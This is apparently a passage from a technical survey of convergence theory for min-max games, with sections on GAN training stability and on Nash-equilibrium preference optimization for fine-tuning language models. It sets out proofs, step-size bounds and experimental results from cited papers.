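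Exact gradients are impractical to compute because the generator's noise has infinitely many possible values and the datasets are large, so training estimates them from samples. Huang and colleagues used between 256 and 4,096 images per step. An earlier section showed that extragradient with equal step sizes can stall even on $xy$ when the gradients are noisy.

Nobody knows a safe step size in advance either. Mescheder and colleagues' theorem only requires "small enough" steps, and computing the eigenvalue bound above requires the derivative matrix at an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and lowered it from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ during most of their runs.

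Guarantees for averaged iterates fail for a more basic reason, which is that averaging two networks' weights does not average their functions. The generators $b\tanh(a\zeta)$ with $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(a, b) = (-1, -1)$ are the same function, but averaging their weights gives the generator with $(a, b) = (0, 0)$, which always outputs zero. Averaging in the sense of the theorems would require keeping every past generator and picking one at random for each image.

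Many GANs nevertheless use a running average of the generator's recent weights, which usually lie close together, as the final generator. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) also pulls the generator toward such an average during training. Its analysis of the one-weight game finds local convergence for any positive pull strength, without a penalty on the discriminator. The pull has an effect similar to adding curvature for the generator, while the gradient penalty adds curvature for the discriminator.

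Finally, GANs are rarely trained with plain gradient steps. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The convergence proofs would still work if this rescaling were fixed. If $F$ is monotone and we multiply its $i$-th coordinate by $r_i > 0$, the result is monotone for the distance that weights coordinate $i$ by $1/r_i$. But Adam's factors change at every step, so the proofs have no single distance that keeps falling. In practice, Huang and colleagues found training on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, unstable when Adam averaged squared gradients over the usual long window ($\beta_2 = 0.999$), so they used at most 0.99. They also turned momentum off because, although they knew negative momentum can help, they didn't want another parameter to tune.

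### Hidden convexity

One line of theory keeps the networks in the analysis and uses the payoff's convex-concave structure in their outputs. A game is hidden convex-concave if its payoff is convex in the first network's output and concave in the second's, whether or not it is convex-concave in the weights.

Suppose first that a single player minimizes $g(\theta) = h(M(\theta))$, where $M(\theta)$ lists the network's outputs on the training data and $h$ is strongly convex with constant $\mu$. Let $J$ be the derivative matrix of $M$ and $\sigma$ its smallest singular value, meaning that $\|J^\top v\| \ge \sigma\|v\|$ for every vector $v$. Then

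$$\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2 = \|J^\top\nabla h\|^2 \ge \sigma^2\|\nabla h\|^2 \ge 2\mu\sigma^2\,(h - \min h).$$

So $g$ satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition even if it isn't convex, as long as $\sigma$ stays above zero during training. A positive $\sigma$ requires at least as many weights as outputs.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that $\sigma$ stays positive for wide enough networks. Their payoff is

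$$I_1(F_\theta) + I_2(F_\theta, G_\phi) - I_3(G_\phi),$$

where $F_\theta$ and $G_\phi$ are the players' networks, $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex in the outputs, and $I_2$ is bilinear in them. Each network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and small random Gaussian initial weights. The players take alternating gradient steps. With high probability, the players converge geometrically to a saddle point. The proof has four steps.

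1. At initialization, a wide network has a large $\sigma$ with high probability.
2. Because the networks are smooth, $\sigma$ stays at least half as large within some radius $R$ of the initial weights.
3. Inside that radius both players satisfy PL conditions, so a weighted sum of the players' distances from optimal play shrinks by a constant factor per step. The step lengths form a geometric series, which bounds the total distance the weights travel.
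4. If the networks are wide enough, the total is less than $R$, so the weights never leave the region where the argument holds.

As shown earlier, players that move at the same speed can cycle forever even when both satisfy PL conditions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis avoid this by giving the minimizer a much smaller step, $\mu^2/(18L^3)$, than the maximizer's $1/L$, where $\mu$ is now the maximizer's PL constant. For $L/\mu = 10$, the minimizer's step is 1,800 times smaller.

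The width must grow like $n^3/d$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the curvature, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$. Ignoring constants, the theorem would require about 40 billion hidden units and $n^3 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ weights in the first layer. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator has about 21 million weights in total.

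A standard GAN also does not have the form this theorem requires. The theorem's bilinear term multiplies the outputs of two networks that each receive fixed data, whereas a GAN feeds the generator's output into the discriminator. If the discriminator is a deep network, its score is not linear in that output.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a second theorem for games where the networks are random and fixed, and the players choose the inputs, as in some adversarial attacks. With a suitable initialization, alternating steps again find an approximate saddle point with high probability. They list deep networks with many layers of fixed width as the main gap between their setting and practice.

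### What trained GANs show

Huang and colleagues tested how well local convergence theory applies to training. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic payoff, $\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(D(G(\zeta)) - D(x))\big]$, which compares each generated image with a real one. This discourages mode dropping, where a generator ignores parts of the data. They proved that training with this payoff and either R1 or R2 converges locally, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues. In the one-weight game, the relativistic payoff has the same field as the original one.

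They then trained small networks on images made of three stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations.

| Payoff | Penalties | Combinations covered | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | diverged | – |
| Original | R1 only | diverged | – |

The theorem covers R1 alone, but it applies only near equilibrium, and training starts far from it. Training with R1 alone diverged early, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 stabilized the relativistic version. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and R1 does not directly penalize that gradient. The second penalty was therefore essential, although the local theorem makes it look redundant. Huang and colleagues also start with a penalty weight ten times its final value because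 the real and generated distributions are far apart early in training.

Using both penalties made it possible to remove most of the tricks in StyleGAN2, an influential earlier GAN, and to use a more modern network. The resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on $256 \times 256$ faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at $64 \times 64$ it scored 2.09 with one network evaluation per image, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79. These scores are evidence of good images, but they don't show that training reached an equilibrium, because FID doesn't measure whether either player could gain by deviating. Mescheder and colleagues remarked that no available metric reliably detects non-convergence in high dimensions.

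Later GANs kept this approach but reduced the computation it needs. Differentiating a penalty that already contains a gradient takes a lot of computation, so *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) instead penalizes the change in the discriminator's score when a little noise is added to an image. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses a similar approximation on only a quarter of each batch, with no loss of quality. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) builds on *Scalable GANs with Transformers* and adds a term that keeps the generator's intermediate images consistent with its final one. Its model reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at $256 \times 256$ with one network evaluation, while the best diffusion model in the paper's comparison reached 1.13 with 500 evaluations.

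A hybrid approach has since done slightly better. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) first trains a generator to imitate a diffusion model and then refines it against a discriminator. The discriminator's learning rate is four times the generator's, in line with theorems that require a faster maximizer. The reported score comes from the checkpoint with the lowest FID during refinement, so it is a best iterate, not a last iterate.

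Li and colleagues trained a generator against a discriminator that reads features from a frozen, pretrained image network after a random mixing step. When they drew the mixing once and kept it fixed, the last iterate's FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. By then the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a steady margin of about 5. The margin fell to about 0 when they drew a new random mixing, so the discriminator had learned to exploit one particular view of the images.

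Li and colleagues redrew the mixing every 5,000 steps, and the late decline disappeared. They also changed the R1 penalty to apply to each score's slope, because their discriminator gives many scores per image and the usual penalty applies only to the slope of their average. Two scores with slopes of 10 and $-10$ have an average slope of zero, so the usual penalty would be zero. But each redraw of the mixing also changes the discriminator's side of the game, so the players are no longer converging to the equilibrium of any one fixed game.

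## Preference games for language models

In a preference game, the two players are language models that each respond to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better response. The judge may be a person or a model trained on people's choices. Developers use such games to fine-tune a model towards responses that people prefer.

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a score for every response and then trains the model to score highly. Scores put responses in order, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes dropping the score and looking for an equilibrium of the preference game.

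### A cycle of three responses

Fix a prompt with $N$ possible responses, and let $P(y, y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. One of the two always wins, so $P(y, y') + P(y', y) = 1$. A policy is a probability vector over responses. If two players use policies $p$ and $q$, the first wins with probability $p^\top Pq$, which it tries to maximize and the second tries to minimize. This is a matrix game like rock-paper-scissors. Since the players are interchangeable, its value is $\tfrac12$, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

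Munos and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people prefer response A to B, 35% prefer B to C and 35% prefer C to A, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. A then beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 67.5% and C beats A 67.5%, so every response loses to another one. The equilibrium assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and each response wins half the time against that mixture.

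A model trained on fitted scores would always answer B, which loses to A 65% of the time. If the shares changed to 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, the model would switch to always answering A, while the equilibrium would move only to 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35.

### A penalty that supplies curvature

In practice, developers also want the tuned model to stay close to a reference model $\rho$, usually the one that training starts from. Munos and colleagues give two reasons. The judge may be less accurate on responses unlike those it has seen, and the reference may be known to be safe. They therefore charge each player for its divergence from the reference:

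$$V_\beta(p, q) = p^\top Pq - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p, \rho) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q, \rho), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The penalty gives the game the curvature that a matrix game lacks. Let $z = (p, q)$ and $w = (p', q')$, and let $F_\beta$ be the field of the penalized game. The $P$ terms cancel in the inner product, as the coupling always does, which leaves

$$\langle F_\beta(z) - F_\beta(w), z - w\rangle = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p, p') + \mathrm{KL}(p', p) + \mathrm{KL}(q, q') + \mathrm{KL}(q', q)\big].$$

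So $F_\beta$ is strongly monotone with constant $\beta$ when KL divergence replaces squared distance. By Pinsker's inequality it is also strongly monotone in the ordinary sense, and the equilibrium is unique. Both players use the same policy $p^*$ there, which satisfies

$$p^*(y) \propto \rho(y)\,e^{(Pp^*)(y)/\beta},$$

where $(Pp^*)(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $p^*$.

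The simplest way to solve this equation is to substitute the current policy into the right-hand side and repeat. In the three-way cycle with equal groups and a uniform reference, each substitution multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by about $0.096/\beta$, so the method converges for $\beta = 0.1$ and moves away from equilibrium for $\beta = 0.05$. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that this iteration converges geometrically when a suitable norm of the preferences is below 1.

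### Geometric convergence of the last iterate

Extragradient removes that restriction on $\beta$. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, simplify a 2021 method by Cen and colleagues. The players are interchangeable, so one policy is enough:

$$\begin{aligned} h(y) &\propto p_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\rho(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta(Pp_t)(y)}, \\ p_{t+1}(y) &\propto p_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\rho(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta(Ph)(y)}. \end{aligned}$$

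This is mirror-prox with a pull towards the reference, and $h$ is the trial point. The proof has three steps.

1. Take logarithms in the second line and use the equation for $p^*$ to eliminate $\rho$. Up to a constant,
$$\ln p_{t+1} - (1 - \eta\beta)\ln p_t - \eta\beta\ln p^* = \eta P(h - p^*).$$
2. Take the inner product with $h - p^*$. The right side becomes zero, because $P + P^\top$ has all entries equal to 1 and the entries of $h - p^*$ sum to zero. Rearranging the left side gives
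$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_{t+1}) ={}& (1 - \eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_t) - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(h, p^*) - (1 - \eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(h, p_t) \\ &- \mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}, h) + \eta\,(p_{t+1} - h)^\top P(h - p_t).\end{aligned}$$
3. Only the last term can be positive. Subtracting $\tfrac12$ from every entry of $P$ doesn't change it and leaves entries of size at most $\tfrac12$. By Pinsker's inequality, the term is then at most $\tfrac\eta2[\mathrm{KL}(p_{t+1}, h) + \mathrm{KL}(h, p_t)]$, which the negative terms absorb if $\eta \le 1/(\beta + \tfrac12)$.

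For such step sizes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_t).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the largest step size, a millionfold reduction takes 76 updates. Zhou and colleagues bound the last term less tightly and require $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2N + 1)$, which raises the count to about 276,000 for 1,000 responses. The difference is much larger for language models, where even 1,000 options per word would give $10^{192}$ possible responses of 64 words.

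Plain mirror descent, without the trial step, also converges geometrically. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem of Sokota and colleagues that gives a contraction factor of $1/(1 + \eta\beta)$ per step when $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, where $L = \tfrac12$ in the norm that suits KL divergence. The millionfold reduction takes about 350 steps for $\beta = 0.1$ and 34,500 for $\beta = 0.01$, while extragradient takes 76 and 698. The number of steps grows as $\kappa^2$ for mirror descent and as $\kappa$ for extragradient.

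Munos and colleagues' original algorithm, Nash-MD, takes a mirror descent step against a mixture of the current policy and the reference. They proved that $\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_T) \le 8/(\beta^2(T+1))$, which guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after 80,000 steps for $\beta = 0.1$. Extragradient reduces the divergence from 1 to 0.01 in 26 steps.

If the win probabilities contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Zhou and colleagues' bound keeps the same factor and adds a floor of $4\sigma^2\ln(3N)/\beta$. With ten responses, $\beta = 0.1$ and each win probability estimated from 100 judgments, the floor is 0.34, which is large given that the divergence from a uniform policy is at most 2.3. The floor doesn't shrink with $\eta$, but that looks like an artifact of the proof, since splitting the noise term differently gives a floor of $8\eta\sigma^2\ln(3N)/\beta$ for $\eta \le 1$ and $\beta \le \tfrac12$.

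### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

At the penalized equilibrium, no response gains from deviating once it has paid the penalty. In the original game, therefore,

$$(Pp^*)(y) \le \tfrac12 + \beta\ln\frac{1}{\rho(y)}.$$

A response that the reference model almost never gives may beat the penalized equilibrium by a wide margin. In the cycle with equal groups, the equilibrium without the penalty is uniform. Suppose the reference model plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalized equilibrium is about $(0.30, 0.63, 0.07)$, and A beats it 59% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is about $(0.37, 0.34, 0.29)$, and A beats it 50.8% of the time.

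If the reference is uniform, the penalty adds at most $2\beta\ln N$ to the duality gap. With $\beta = \epsilon/(4\ln N)$, Zhou and colleagues reach a gap of $\epsilon$ in the original game in $O(1/(\eta\epsilon))$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. But sampling from a uniform reference over all strings of words would produce gibberish. With a real reference model, the penalized equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. This factor is small compared with how much the probabilities of long texts differ.

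To reach the original equilibrium, Wang and colleagues solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference and repeat. This is the proximal point method with KL divergence. In the example, the divergence from the uniform equilibrium is 0.51 at the start and 0.36 after the first round with $\beta = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give no overall convergence rate.

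Another option is to drop the penalty from the game, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. They use the optimistic method and prove a duality gap of order $1/T$ for the average of the policies. They note that the last iterate may not converge, but their algorithm outputs it. Sampling from the average would mean storing every past model, as with GANs.

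The last-iterate result in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* also needs no regularization penalty, but it assumes an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. This is a strong assumption for language models, because every response would have to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, even nonsense that loses to every other response.

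### From a table of probabilities to a network

All these theorems treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every response. A language model has far fewer weights than responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. As in GANs, the objective is also no longer convex in the weights.

Earlier methods usually wrote each update as an inner minimization problem and took a few gradient steps on it, leaving an error that the theorems ignore. Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner problem. They draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ uniformly and penalize the squared difference between

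$$\ln\frac{p(y)\,\rho(y')}{p(y')\,\rho(y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(Pq)(y) - (Pq)(y')}{\beta},$$

where the opponent $q$ is $p_t$ for the trial step and $h$ for the real step. On a table, one gradient step on this loss, suitably scaled, is exactly the extragradient update. On a network the two differ, because the gradient step moves shared weights. Zhou and colleagues also can't draw uniformly from meaningful responses, so they sample from the current model at a high temperature, restricted to its ten likeliest next words.

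Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze updates to the weights themselves. Their basic method takes a policy gradient step against a frozen copy of the current model. The step improves the model against that copy, but the next step uses a new copy, so the objective changes.

Let $G$ bound how fast the probabilities change with the weights, and let $m$ be the constant in an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with slack $\epsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}$, which accounts for what the network cannot represent. If $\beta m \ge G^2$, the model's worst-case loss in the penalized game shrinks geometrically under exact gradients, down to a floor of order $\epsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}/m$. With sampled gradients, the proof requires batch sizes that grow during training.

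To remove the condition on $\beta$, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the policy near its previous version, and solve the resulting sequence of easier games approximately. After $k$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_k) \le (1 + \eta/2)^{-k}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_0) + \frac{2\epsilon}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the second penalty, $\beta/\eta$, and $\epsilon$ measures how inexactly each round solves its game. For $\beta = 0.1$ the floor is $200\epsilon$, so small errors in each round matter a great deal.

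The assumptions hold for softmax tables and for networks in which any small change to the weights changes the output probabilities. The language model trained in the paper is not in the second class because it was fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a product of two small matrices to each weight matrix. Multiplying one of these matrices by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the model unchanged.

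### What happened when people trained models

| Source | Proved for | Model trained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | table, last iterate | text summarizer | 59.8% against an RLHF model |
| Wang and colleagues | table, last iterate | Gemma-2B | 79.5% against its starting model, with 10.9% ties |
| Zhou and colleagues | table, last iterate | Gemma-2-2B | 53–56% against Nash-MD |
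| Zhang and colleagues | table, average | Mistral-7B | 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 35.3% for the best baseline |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | weights, last iterate | Gemma-3-4B | 56.3% against Online IPO |

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The strongest baseline there was *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which uses mirror descent on the penalized game. Zhang and colleagues' method also led on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, by 48.6% to 44.2%, but trailed on the Arena-Hard benchmark, by 36.4% to 37.0%. Online IPO is essentially Tiapkin and colleagues' basic method without the second penalty.

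Munos and colleagues caution that their comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods learn from different judge models. Their results do support training against a mixture. The figure in the table comes from training against an opponent that is mostly the current model with a little of the reference mixed in. Pure self-play won only 48.9% against the RLHF model, and training only against the reference won 14.8%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure with Gemma-2B, which won only 30.1% of comparisons with its starting point after training without self-play on the same number of prompts.

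Zhou and colleagues' experiment also departs from their theorem by evaluating the best iterates instead of the last. They trained for ten epochs and compared each method's two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference model, which for extragradient came from epochs 5 and 8. The same model supplied the training signal and judged the outputs. Extragradient beat Wang and colleagues' method only narrowly, with win rates of 50.6% to 53.1%. Nash-MD lost head to head to Wang and colleagues' method but did slightly better against the reference model. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive, but the results do not form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model.

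Tiapkin and colleagues found that extragradient's two steps were not enough to stabilize training on a small synthetic game with a neural policy, where their own method did best. They did not repeat the comparison on a language model, because they estimated that the existing extragradient and Nash-MD code would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

A win rate against a few baselines is also weak evidence of how close a model is to equilibrium. The duality gap depends on the best possible opponent, and finding that opponent means training another language model. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) studies a related kind of self-play training and acknowledges that its guarantee covers the average of the models, while practitioners evaluate the last one.

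*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most of the convergence proofs assume the judge's preferences are fixed and known. Its method must instead learn from sampled comparisons, and trains an opponent to find responses worth comparing. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) finds no general convergence guarantee for self-play with more than two players, but shows that if gradient ascent converges in its multi-player games, the limit is an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy.
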